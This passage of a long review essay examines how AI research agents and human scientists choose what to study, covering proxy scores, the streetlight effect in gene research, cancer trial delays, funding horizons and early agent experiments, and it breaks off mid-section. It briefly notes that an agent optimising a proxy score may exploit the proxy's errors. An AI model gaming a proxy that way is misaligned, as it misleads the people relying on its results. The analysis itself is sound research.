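The order reverses for proxy scores. The winning candidate averages 3.85 in the laboratory with the worse proxy and 2.51 in the one with the better proxy. An agent free to choose its own test, and judged by its best candidate's proxy score, would choose the cheap, less accurate test and do slightly worse on what matters. It could not detect the mistake from its own records, because that requires estimating r, which requires measuring the true outcome for at least some candidates.

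In this model, more testing never lowers the expected true value, which supports Hanson's side of the argument. At worst, a weak proxy wastes effort. This assumes that the proxy correlates with true value as well among the highest scorers as among ordinary candidates. If an agent designs candidates to score well, it may find some that exploit errors in the proxy, and the true value of the top scorers can then be much lower than r × x.

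### Can importance itself be the objective?

If agents neglect what their objectives omit, designers could try adding a score for importance. The calculation above would apply to questions instead of candidates, with r as the correlation between the score and true importance. Even a modest correlation would make choosing by score better than choosing at random. But it would be hard to find out what r is and what else raises the score.

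In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi examines systems that predict coming discoveries or recommend research ideas. Developers train these systems on observable signals such as citations, experts' ratings, or whether two concepts will appear together in a future paper. They hope these signals correlate with whether an idea is worth pursuing, which nobody can observe directly. But two concepts may also appear together because funding is plentiful or because the researchers already know one another, and a system that predicts such pairings accurately has to learn those influences too. Khosrowi warns against concluding that a line of research is good because it is likely, or because it is unlikely.

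A score can correlate strongly with importance and still strongly favour questions that are easy to measure. Suppose a score gives equal weight to importance and ease of measurement, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. The score's correlation with importance is then 0.71. The best-scoring question out of 10,000 is on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in both importance and ease of measurement. A question at that level is easier to measure than about 99.7% of all questions.

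A system that predicts which research topics will flourish becomes harder to evaluate once people use it. If laboratories take up a topic because of the system's prediction, the prediction comes true whether or not the topic deserved attention. Accuracy shows that the system has learned how researchers choose topics if nobody has yet followed its predictions, but after that it may show only that the system influences them. Khosrowi distinguishes several possible effects on research, including speeding up work that people would have done anyway, opening up worthwhile work that they would have missed, and closing off worthwhile work that they would otherwise have done. Telling these effects apart requires knowing what researchers would have studied without the system, and Khosrowi calls for simulations and experiments to find out.

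People could set the goals and values and leave the system to recommend research that serves them. Khosrowi doubts that this is always possible, because researchers often discover what they value during an inquiry. Concerns about bias in machine learning, for example, arose as the research progressed and then changed its direction. People who compete for publications and funding may also accept recommendations without much reflection. These objections are mainly conceptual, and Khosrowi acknowledges that it is still unclear how widely scientists will adopt such systems. The objections are grounds for requiring independent validation of an importance score, but not evidence that it would do worse than a funding committee.

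The same shift could happen without any explicit score. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, point out that scientists' criteria for what to pursue are often unspoken and include the labour a project requires. As AI cuts that labour, more topics become feasible. They worry that the criteria may then drift towards whatever AI makes easy, without anyone deciding this. They report no measurement of such a drift.

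Bisht and colleagues make the stronger claim that every machine-learning technique relies on a numerical signal, such as a loss or a reward, which pushes research involving AI towards problems that people can quantify. Many techniques also need large amounts of data in a convenient form, which narrows the range of problems further. But choosing a problem requires judgements about theoretical significance and the needs of a field, and these judgements are hard to specify formally.

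The argument is convincing for a system built to optimise one property, such as the stability of a crystal, but it is incomplete for language-model agents. These agents are trained on numerical scores, yet the questions they later propose need not have numerical answers, just as a person who learned from graded exams can still ask an ungraded question. Whether this training affects which questions they choose is an empirical matter.

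One opposing view that Bisht and colleagues consider is that larger models and better supporting software will close the gap. They reply that the problems arise earlier, in the training data and objectives. They cite a study in which the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in task success and the supporting software for only 1.5%. This result counts against relying on software, but better models could still help. The study also measured success on given tasks, not the choice of tasks.

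Others see successes such as AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, as signs that full autonomy is near. Bisht and colleagues reply that scientists had formally stated AlphaFold's problem fifty years earlier and had a clear test for a solution. AlphaFold's success shows that AI does very well once people have made a question measurable, but it reveals little about which questions AI would choose. Bisht and colleagues also respond to the suggestion that human oversight will become a formality as systems improve, arguing that people will step back only from tasks where designers have solved these problems.

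The most serious objection is that human scientists are also biased and often wrong. Bisht and colleagues reply that AI should be compared with science as a whole, where replication and criticism correct individual errors. They also found that models from different companies propose similar hypotheses, so consulting more AI systems may not provide the same correction. But peer review and replication mainly test published answers, and do much less for questions that nobody asks. Bisht and colleagues also note that career incentives steer scientists away from long, risky problems. Human science may therefore set a lower standard for choosing questions than their reply implies.

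They propose training AI systems on public reviews of papers or, better still, of research proposals, because reviewers judge a proposal before they know the results. This would give a model examples of judgement where no benchmark exists. But Khosrowi's problem also applies here, since a reviewer may have favoured a project for any reason, including the promise of quick, measurable results.

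## Experiments and records of human researchers searching where data exist

Agents have been choosing experiments for only a few years, but records of how people choose them go back decades. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) uses a model, a laboratory experiment and forty years of data on disease genes to show how people who think clearly and learn from one another's results can all end up searching in the same place.

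### How a fairly good result can stop a search

In the model, a group of people chooses among several projects in each of two periods. A project has a low, medium or high value. Everyone knows how common each value is, but not which projects have it. People choose in turn and can see what others have picked. At the end of the first period, everyone learns the value of every project that anyone tried. Earnings from the two periods add up, and a project pays its full value to each person who picks it.

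Suppose five people choose among five projects over two periods, and each project is worth 0 with probability 0.6, 5 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.2. With no other information, each person tries a different project in the first period and earns 3 on average. The chance that at least one of the five projects is worth 10 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In the second period everyone takes the best project found, which is worth 7.97 on average, so each person expects 10.97 in total.

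Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 5. Picking it in both periods yields 10. A person who tries an unknown project instead earns 3 on average in the first period. In the second period, that person has a 20% chance of having a project worth 10 and otherwise picks the one worth 5, for an average of 6. The total is 9, which is less than 10, so nobody explores. Each person gets 10, and the chance of a breakthrough falls from 67% to zero.

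The group would have gained from exploration. A single explorer would lose 1 on average, but each of the other four would gain 1, because a success would show them which project to choose next. If four people tried the unknown projects and the fifth took the known one, they would average 11.35. The information does harm only because each person acts on it separately and ignores what the others could learn.

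If the other numbers stay the same, the trap exists only when the medium project is worth between 4 and about 5.6. Below 4, an individual does better by exploring, and above about 5.6, the group does better with the known project than with no information. The trap also depends on the short horizon. Over four periods, a lone explorer would average 3 + 3 × 6 = 21, while someone who stayed with the known project would get 20, so at least one person would explore. Hoelzemann and colleagues acknowledge that a model with continuous learning would capture research better.

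Competition also weakens the trap. If a project pays only the first three people who pick it, the other two have to look elsewhere, and the chance of a breakthrough rises from zero to 36%. Science may have fairly little competition of this kind, since Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-up projects receive about 79% as many citations as similar projects that came first.

### The experiment with hidden gems

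To see whether people behave this way, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran an online experiment in Vienna in December 2024 with 180 participants, mostly students. Groups of five searched five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% chance), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). In a typical round, the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11 respectively. Each round had two periods, as in the model, and in some rounds the screen showed everyone the gem in one mountain before they chose. The table gives averages for the main version, in which everyone who chose a mountain received the full value of its gem.

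| Gem shown at the start | Other mountains explored | Diamond found, if there was one | Earnings as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| Topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| Ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| Diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

After adjusting for differences between sessions and rounds, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate that showing groups a ruby lowered their payoffs by about 5% and made them 56% less likely to find the diamond. The loss came entirely in the second period. In the first period, groups that saw a ruby earned more than groups that saw nothing, so a sponsor who checked halfway would have concluded that the information helped.

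Participants explored more than the model predicts. Under the model, nobody should have left the ruby, but almost half of these groups found the diamond. Much of this extra exploration may come from differences in temperament, since less risk-averse participants were more likely to try an unknown mountain.

Competition had roughly the predicted effect. When only three people could profit from a mountain, showing a ruby reduced the chance of finding the diamond by about 24 percentage points, though this estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 90 relevant rounds. When only the first person could profit, showing a ruby made no difference to exploration or discovery.

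The experiment shows a streetlight effect without measurability bias, because all the mountains were equally easy to explore. Participants stayed with the ruby because they knew its value.

### Forty years of disease genes

Scientists who look for the genetic cause of a disease face a similar choice among more than 19,000 genes. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare condition that causes extremely low HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Researchers focused on that gene and didn't identify the real cause, a different gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, produced only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause by 1991, after a similar number of publications.

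To test whether this pattern is general, Hoelzemann and colleagues used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They treated scores in the top tenth as breakthroughs, those between the 60th and 90th percentiles as medium and the rest as low. They then compared diseases whose highest-scoring gene found by 2000 was medium with diseases where it was low, adjusting for disease type and number of publications.

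The paper's summary, which covers 3,864 diseases, reports that a medium early find made a later breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely and delayed it by 2.8 years. Its detailed tables cover 5,519 diseases and show smaller effects of 10.5 points and 1.7 years. The smaller figures are safer to rely on because the paper includes the full regressions for them. The timing fits the proposed mechanism, since the number of new genes explored each year fell by about 24% of the average after a medium find, with no sign of a decline beforehand.

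A medium find might also mean that the disease has no better gene to discover, so further searching would be pointless. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on only the diseases for which scientists had found a high-scoring gene by 2019. Among these, scientists still took longer to find the high-scoring gene for diseases with a medium early find.

Diseases with medium early finds may also differ from the others in some hidden way. To address this, the study uses the fact that many human genes have a close counterpart in laboratory mice. Having a counterpart makes a gene cheaper to study, and scientists got to these genes about 2.6 years earlier than to others. For some diseases, a large share of the genes with mouse counterparts happen to be of medium value, so scientists who start with those genes are more likely to find a medium one first. For Tangier disease, 7 of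 the 27 candidate genes with mouse counterparts were medium, compared with 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome. The study uses this share as an instrument, meaning a source of variation that should affect breakthroughs only by changing what scientists find early.

Estimates using the instrument also suggest fewer breakthroughs and longer delays. They are much larger (60 percentage points and 16 years), but they aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the comparison group now includes diseases that already had a breakthrough by 2000. The instrument may also be imperfect, because if more of a disease's convenient genes are medium, fewer of them can be high, so there may be less to find.

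The score is another weakness. DisGeNET's formula adds points for mouse experiments and for the number of publications, so a gene can score higher partly because researchers chose to study it. Hoelzemann and colleagues show that higher scores go with more patents and approved drugs, which suggests the score also captures something useful. But when they used scores from 2015 instead of 2020, the drop in breakthroughs shrank to about 5 points and was only marginally significant.

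The evidence on competition is weaker here than in the laboratory. In the quarter of diseases with the fewest lead scientists, a medium early find reduced breakthroughs by about 17 points. In the quarter with the most, the estimated reduction was 4 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero but too imprecise to rule out a 17-point drop. The estimated delays were almost the same in both groups, at 2.5 and 2.3 years.

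### Why many genes go unstudied

The mouse result suggests that convenience influences which genes scientists study first. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) examined how long that influence lasts in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*. They trained a statistical model to predict the number of publications on a gene from 430 of its chemical, physical and biological properties. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, and just 15 of the properties predicted the ranking almost as well. These included the length of the gene, how much RNA and protein cells make from it, and how strongly the protein repels water. Biologists had long suspected that all of these affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. Adding the number of publications on counterpart genes in other species to the model raised the correlation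 to 0.87.

The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The same kind of model predicted funding from the US National Institutes of Health with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for a model that used only the known links between genes and diseases. Funding was therefore more closely related to a gene's tractability and history than to its known medical relevance.

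Cost alone doesn't seem to explain this persistence. Stoeger and colleagues found that 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full publication, although 83% of those genes already had data that could guide experiments. Attention to genes has also stayed about as unequal as it was in 2000, even though the Human Genome Project has since made the sequence of every gene available. These findings are evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis that cheaper measurement will draw researchers to neglected questions.

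Some of the inequality is reasonable, because heavily studied genes tend to be important. Stoeger and colleagues found them three to five times more likely than little-studied genes to show genetic signs of importance, such as a low tolerance for damaging mutations, but they received about 13 times as much attention. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* that the most-studied genes have changed less during evolution, which usually indicates an important function. The less-studied genes tend to be active at lower levels and in fewer tissues, so they may still be harder to work with. These correlations don't show how much of the neglect comes from each of lower importance, real difficulty and habit.

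Experiments that measure thousands of genes at once separate these causes better, because an obscure gene is no harder to measure in them than a famous one. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) collected 909 such studies and compared the genes each experiment flagged as significant with those the researchers mentioned in the title or abstract.

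| Type of experiment | What it detects | Studies | Genes flagged | Flagged genes in a title or abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR screen | Genes whose loss changes a cell | 15 | 9,268 | 18 |
| Transcriptomics | Genes that become more or less active | 148 | 18,295 | 161 |
| Affinity purification with mass spectrometry | Proteins that bind to one another | 296 | 7,919 | 311 |
| Genome-wide association | Genes with variants linked to a trait | 450 | 1,043 | 413 |

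In the CRISPR and transcriptomics studies, the flagged genes had previously been studied about as much as genes in general, but the few that researchers highlighted were much better known. Later papers that cited these studies mostly favored well-known genes to the same degree or slightly less. The understudied genes therefore dropped out between measurement and publication.

Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular genes, so fear of going uncited doesn't justify passing over the less-studied ones. They saw no such advantage in high-throughput work, however. Practical obstacles to follow-up probably contribute to the neglect. Researchers highlighted genes more often if a ready-made plasmid (a ring of DNA for experiments on the gene) or a compound that acts on the gene was available, although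 these supplies may also exist because the gene had already received attention. A title has room for only a few names, so researchers may still have considered a gene they left out.

Medical need doesn't seem to stop researchers from favoring what has already been studied. Richardson and colleagues note that 44% of the promising Alzheimer's targets identified by a US government initiative had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. Similarly, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that researchers in the pandemic ignored genes flagged in genome-wide data unless the genes were already well known, though it was too early to tell how important the ignored genes were.

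### When cheaper data narrow research and when they widen it

Phaser, one of the tools Clancy compares to streetlights, is a program that has helped biologists work out the three-dimensional structure of proteins since 2003, but only if they already know the structure of a close relative. Kim found in a 2023 study that after Phaser's release, solved structures increased by 7% in protein families with a known structure, relative to families without one. The additional structures seemed less valuable, since many never appeared in a journal article or a patent citation. This relative increase doesn't establish that work on families without a known structure declined.

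From 1985 to 1995, a private operator sold images from NASA's Landsat satellites for $4,400 each and barred buyers from sharing them. In 1995 the US government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed free sharing. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, examined about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat. To isolate the effect of access, they compared places that had many clear images before 1985 with places where clouds and technical faults had left few. Cheaper access should matter more where more images existed, and they estimate that it tripled publications about the well-covered places.

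Research also became more varied. Scientists who had not used Landsat when it was expensive introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 for established users. Their papers were 15% more likely to add a new location and introduced more new words per paper (2.49 compared with 1.73), a rough sign of new topics. One group of new terms concerned a freshwater snail that spreads disease in parts of China. Nagaraj and colleagues call the findings on new locations descriptive, not causal, and a new place or word does not necessarily make a question important.

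Gold exploration is a better test of value, because a deposit is worth something whether or not it was easy to find. *The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022) compares regions that Landsat mapped earlier with those it mapped later because of accidents of timing and cloud cover. Mapping nearly doubled the rate of significant gold discoveries, and the share made by new entrants rose from about 10% to 25%. An earlier version, *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (2015), suggests this was because large firms could often pay for alternatives such as aerial surveys, while small firms relied mainly on public information.

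These results are compatible with the gem experiment. Showing a ruby reveals the value of one option and makes the others look worse. A satellite image makes a region easier to investigate without revealing what it is worth, and Landsat provided images of most of the planet. Hoelzemann and colleagues accordingly recommend broad public datasets and include the Human Genome Project among their examples. But the genome sequence did little to spread researchers' attention across genes, possibly because images of different regions are about equally usable, whereas follow-up work on a gene depends on animals, antibodies and other supplies that exist mainly for popular genes.

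Broad data can also mislead. Tranchero, who also worked on the gem experiment, studied how drug companies responded to genome-wide association studies, which scan the whole genome for links to a disease. The studies stimulated investment, but about a third of it went to links that turned out to be false. Companies with more knowledge of the field invested less and chose better.

### What carries over to AI agents

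Free-riding need not affect a team of AI agents that shares its results and has a common objective. Hoelzemann and colleagues attribute the losses in their model to the conflict between individual and group interests, not to limited reasoning. In the example with five projects, a team that maximised its total earnings would send four agents to the unknown projects and one to the known project, and earn an average of 11.35 per agent. The conflict returns if developers reward each agent for its own results, or if five companies each run an agent and publish what it finds.

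A common objective doesn't help if the team counts only its next result, because the known project is then worth 5 and an unknown one only 3, so nobody explores. The agents also have to coordinate. People in the model can see what others have already picked, but agents that share only finished results might all choose the same unknown project, especially if they run on the same AI model. The chance of a breakthrough would then be 20%, compared with 59% if they divided the four unknown projects between them.

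Human groups do some exploring without anyone planning it, because their members differ. The participants who left the ruby tended to mind risk less. Copies of one AI model may not vary in this way unless a designer adds variation, so they could follow the theoretical model's pessimistic prediction more closely than people did. The experiment did not test AI agents, and they might equally explore more than the students did.

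Hoelzemann and colleagues warn that AI systems trained on uneven historical data may reproduce the streetlight effect, though they also credit AlphaFold with broad predictions beyond well-studied areas. An agent could examine all 18,295 genes flagged in the transcriptomics studies without being constrained by career concerns or the length of an abstract. But if it ranked them by how much supporting literature it could find, it would favour the same well-known genes as the human authors. It would also face the same shortage of supplies for physical experiments on the others.

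The Landsat result may transfer least well to agents. Research spread to new places largely because cheaper images brought in new people, who tended to study regions close to home. Additional copies of an agent have no home region to draw questions from, so adding them doesn't necessarily add points of view. Cheaper data might still widen what agents study if more varied people direct them.

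## Natural experiments on funding and early measurable results

Researchers favour well-documented genes partly because the data already exist. They can also neglect a question because its answer takes years to arrive, even when they know how to obtain it. Slow questions often differ from fast ones in other ways, so economists look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to how promising a question is, such as a regulator's rules, changes how long researchers must wait for a result that counts.

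### Cancer trials and the wait for a result

The most detailed evidence comes from *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015), which starts with lung cancer. In the previous five years, US regulators had approved eight lung cancer drugs, all for patients with the most advanced form of the disease. They had never approved a drug to prevent it.

A company that wants to sell a cancer drug usually has to show that the drug extends patients' lives, which takes longer if the patients would have lived for many years without it. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One enrolled patients whose cancer had spread, followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in total. The other enrolled patients whose cancer had not spread, followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years. A private company paid for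 the short trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

In their model, long trials reduce a company's incentive to develop a drug in two ways. First, companies normally patent a drug before trials begin, and the patent lasts 20 years, so a longer trial leaves less time to sell without competition. Suppose society values each year of a drug's use at 95% of the year before. If testing takes L years, the patent covers 1 − 0.95^(20 − L) of the drug's total value to society, which is 58% after a three-year trial and 10% after an 18-year trial. Second, the company may be more impatient than society. If it discounts by a further 5% a year, it gives the drug's first year on the market 86% as much weight as society does when the trial takes three years, and 40% when it takes 18.

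To see whether research follows this pattern, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records.

| Patients or purpose | Share surviving five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | Not recorded, but generally low | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
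| Cancer still in one place | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevention | Not applicable | 523 |

They then divided the data into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The relationship was similar when they adjusted for the number of patients, compared stages of the same cancer, or left out cancers that had spread to distant organs.

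*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* presents its own data as contradicting this result, because companies mainly sponsor trials in breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and many patients with three of these survive for a long time. But these cancers are also very common, so a list of the most-studied cancers can't separate the effect of survival time from that of market size, which Budish and colleagues adjusted for.

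### Separating delay from scientific difficulty

Early-stage cancer might attract fewer trials because it is harder to treat, not because the trials take longer. To distinguish these explanations, Budish and colleagues used surrogate endpoints, measurements that regulators accept in place of longer survival. For leukaemias and lymphomas, regulators have long accepted blood cell counts and related bone marrow measures, which respond to treatment much sooner than death rates. In a sample of approved drugs, 92% of approvals for these blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with 53% for other cancers.

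Among blood cancers, where trials can use a quicker endpoint, patient groups with better survival had no fewer trials. The shortage of trials for patients with long survival appeared only in other cancers. At the same survival rate, blood cancers had about 112% more trials overall than other cancers. This suggests that difficulty of treatment was not the only reason early-stage cancers attracted few trials.

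Blood cancers attracted more trials only where the surrogate saves time. When patients have short survival times, it saves little, and the two kinds of cancer had similar numbers of trials. This is what one would expect if delay were the cause. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have attracted more trials for these patients too. The comparison can't exclude every alternative, since treatments for slow-moving blood cancers could be unusually promising for some separate reason.

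This shows that delay discourages research, but not that it discourages research too much. Society also benefits from getting a treatment sooner, so some preference for fast trials is reasonable. To test whether private funders' preference is excessive, Budish and colleagues compared publicly and privately funded trials. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer public trials and 13% fewer private ones. The difference of 4.4 percentage points is about a third of the private decline. Of roughly 120 trials that lasted longer than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were public.

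Public funding is an imperfect measure of what society should want. Public agencies may fund slow trials because companies don't, in which case the gap between publicly and privately funded trials would overstate companies' bias against slow trials. Sponsorship data were also missing for about half the trials. Still, the history of cancer prevention drugs fits the same account. Regulators had approved six, all of which relied on a surrogate endpoint or on publicly funded trials. The makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for example, could show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, without waiting for cancers to develop.

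### The cost of delay, and of a bad shortcut

To estimate the years of life lost to the delays, Budish and colleagues compared improvements in survival between 1973 and 2003 for blood cancers and other cancers. If the other cancers had improved as much as the blood cancers did, their five-year survival rates in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In the data, going from a 0% to a 100% chance of surviving five years corresponds to 8.1 extra years of life, so the shortfall is about 1.07 years per patient. Across US patients diagnosed in 2003, that adds up to around 890,000 lost life-years.

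The estimate is very uncertain. At $100,000 per life-year, the loss is $89 billion, but the 95% confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, or about 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years. It also measures the loss from the whole delay, not just from companies' excessive response to it, since even a perfectly patient funder would run more trials if results came faster.

The survival gains suggest that the surrogates for blood cancers were good ones. A surrogate that doesn't predict survival could attract just as many trials without helping patients. *Cancer medicines*, a critical commentary, argues that the private sector can now set the research agenda, and that the surrogates offering the fastest route to market have dominated trials whether or not they are valid. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers*, only a third of trials in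 these cancers use overall survival as a primary endpoint, including half of lung cancer trials and 12% of breast cancer trials. A common alternative, how long patients live before the disease gets worse, very often fails as a substitute for overall survival.

Surrogates may also save less time than expected. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* points out that validating one takes many trials. It adds that surrogates have probably changed which patients companies test new drugs in. Companies used to start with advanced disease, where trials were short, and move to earlier stages later. With a surrogate, they can start with earlier-stage patients, who are a larger market, and give up some of the speed. The article presents this as a drawback, but Budish and colleagues would also expect a valid surrogate to shift trials towards earlier-stage patients. Whether patients benefit depends on how well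 the surrogate predicts clinical outcomes.

Companies have little reason to pay for that validation, because their competitors would benefit too. Budish and colleagues give the example of the Framingham Heart Study, a decades-long, US government-funded study that identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as critical risk factors for heart disease. Later trials helped validate both measures, and regulators accepted them. Most of the common heart drugs, including statins, then reached the market on evidence that they lowered one or the other.

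### Funding with a longer horizon

Unlike the cancer study, which looks at how soon results arrive, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looks at how long funders will wait for them. It compares two ways of funding academic biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder, appoints researchers for five years without tying the money to a project. Its first review is lenient, and researchers who lose their appointment keep some funding for two more years. A standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lasts three to five years and pays for a defined project, and funding ends if the agency doesn't renew it.

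The institute picks outstanding people, so comparing them with ordinary grant holders would mostly show that it chooses well. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mainly on NIH grants. They used each scientist's earlier career record, including publications, to estimate the probability of appointment. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the appointed investigators, and compared how the two groups' output changed over time.

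Appointment raised the number of papers by an estimated 39% and the number among the top 1% most cited by 96%. Investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues see these flops as a sign of greater risk-taking. But flops rose no more than papers in general, so the change in the investigators' topics is stronger evidence. They used newer keywords than the comparison group and moved further from what they had studied before.

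The result can't be attributed to the longer horizon alone, because Howard Hughes investigators also received more money, more prestige and detailed feedback from eminent scientists, and the institute may have seen promise in them that publication records don't show. The study measured novelty and citations, but not whether the new questions were harder to measure. It is good evidence that, among elite scientists, patient, flexible funding is associated with exploration, but weaker evidence that patient funding by itself shifts work towards questions that take a long time to answer.

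### Rewards for staying with a known topic

Most scientists have no such protection, and their publications suggest that they are cautious. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts to map a growing network of chemicals, in which a link joins two chemicals that appear in the same article. A paper can repeat a known link, add a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a new chemical.

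| Strategy | Share of links, 1983–2008 | Average citations per article | Chance of success needed to match repeating, in relative terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat known links | 85.8% | 8.38 | 1 |
| Add a new link | 12.4% | 11.00 | 0.76 |
| Introduce a new chemical | 1.8% | 12.90 | 0.65 |

The last column comes from dividing the citation averages. A project that adds a new link gets more citations if it succeeds, but on average these make up for the added risk only if the project is at most 24% less likely to succeed than a repeat project. Foster and colleagues think the real difference in risk is larger, so a scientist who wanted only citations should stay with known links. They couldn't check this directly, because failed projects usually leave no publication. Prize winners introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists did, which suggests that some people take the risk in the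 hope of exceptional recognition.

The mix of strategies barely changed in 25 years, although the ratio of unexplored to known links grew from 22 to 188. Most unexplored links are probably worthless, and studying a known link again can help confirm a doubtful finding or explain how a drug works. The figures therefore show a strong preference for the familiar but can't establish that it is excessive.

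In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues modelled science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover a network of links between molecules. They found that biomedical scientists concentrate on the surroundings of central, important molecules, which probably helps careers but slows discovery, especially in mature fields. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), the team tested thousands of alternative strategies on a supercomputer. The efficient strategies became riskier and looked for more distant connections as a field matured, while real fields became more conservative. The team compared how quickly strategies uncover the network, and a strategy that uncovers links quickly will not necessarily find the most important ones.

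### What it takes to move a scientist

Scientists' caution can keep them from taking up a neglected topic even when a funder offers money for it. *The Elasticity of Science*, a 2020 paper by the economist Kyle Myers, studied NIH competitions for research on specified topics. Myers compared the text of each call with scientists' earlier publications to estimate how the money available and the distance from their existing work affected their decision to apply. He found that getting scientists to change direction even slightly took a substantial amount of money. The extra cost may still have been worthwhile, because the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists.

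Some of this reluctance is sensible. In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers had moved from their previous work. The further they moved, the less impact the new work had, and this penalty has grown over five decades. It also affected scientists who switched to COVID-19 research, so it isn't limited to people who changed topic because their earlier work was going badly. A scientist who declines to move to a more important question may therefore be right that someone else would answer it better.

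Continuing with the same line of research also carries risks. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning after 2012. Those who adapted slowly lost citation rank, while those who moved selectively towards the new methods and kept some connection with their earlier expertise did best.

### Which of these pressures an agent shares

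An AI agent has no career to protect and owns no patents. It hasn't spent twenty years mastering one technique, so it should be easier to redirect than a scientist, at least for work on a computer. To the extent that these factors cause the bias in scientists, the human evidence gives little reason to expect the same bias in agents.

But career risk may matter less to the argument than it seems, because the break-even calculation by Foster and colleagues assumes a scientist who is indifferent to risk. Like that scientist, an agent trained to maximise its expected number of successful results would choose repeat projects if the extra credit for new ones didn't make up for their higher failure rate.

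A time limit on an agent's run is partly like a patent term, too, which starts at invention. If developers score an agent after 48 hours, an experiment that needs 50 hours adds nothing to the score, however valuable its result. Patents can also affect agents indirectly, because a drug company that avoids slow trials is unlikely to assign its agents to questions that need them.

The credit horizon applies most directly to automated agents. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, designers often multiply a reward's value by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward after 200 steps has to be almost seven times as large as one after 10 steps to count equally. Many training methods for language models don't discount later rewards this way and give one score at the end of a task, so the horizon depends on the length of the task.

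For research agents, intermediate scores are also a clear counterpart to visible milestones. The cancer results suggest that a reliable early score could lead agents to work on questions that take a long time to answer, and that a poor one could lead them to spend their time on results that mean little. Drug companies at least have a regulator that decides which endpoints count, but an agent that picks its own measure of progress has no such check unless its operators provide one.

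The parallel between companies and automated research agents is weakest in how rewards affect their choices. A company responds to the profits it expects from its next project. A closed-loop system that chooses experiments with an acquisition function is similar, because changing the function changes its next choice. A language-model agent usually receives no reward while it works, and any preference for quick results comes from its training or instructions. A new reward would change its behaviour only after more training, and a preference learned on short tasks might or might not extend to months-long research.

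The cancer study suggests a way to test whether delayed credit causes agents to neglect slow questions. Experimenters could give agents slow and fast questions of similar value and cost, and provide a reliable early indicator for half of each. If delayed credit causes the neglect, the indicator should increase work on the slow questions and make little difference to the fast ones. If agents avoid the slow questions even with the indicator, something else is the cause.

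## Controlled experiments on AI research agents

Since 2025, researchers have tested directly how AI agents choose what to measure. An agent that misses something important in these experiments may prefer measurements that take few resources, prefer tasks on which it is likely to succeed, or search badly. The reason matters because reducing the resources needed for measurements would help an agent that avoids demanding ones, but not an agent that never thinks to look in the right place.

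### A peak that the agents rarely found

*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) provides the clearest case of bad search. Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, had to discover an unknown equation by experiment. They could set three inputs and measure one output. The output rose and levelled off with the first input, fell smoothly as the second increased and did not depend on the third. It also had a sharp peak in a band covering 7% of the second input's range, with a height of up to 31 times the standard deviation of the measurement noise. Cang did not tell the agents about the peak and gave them four starting conditions outside the band.

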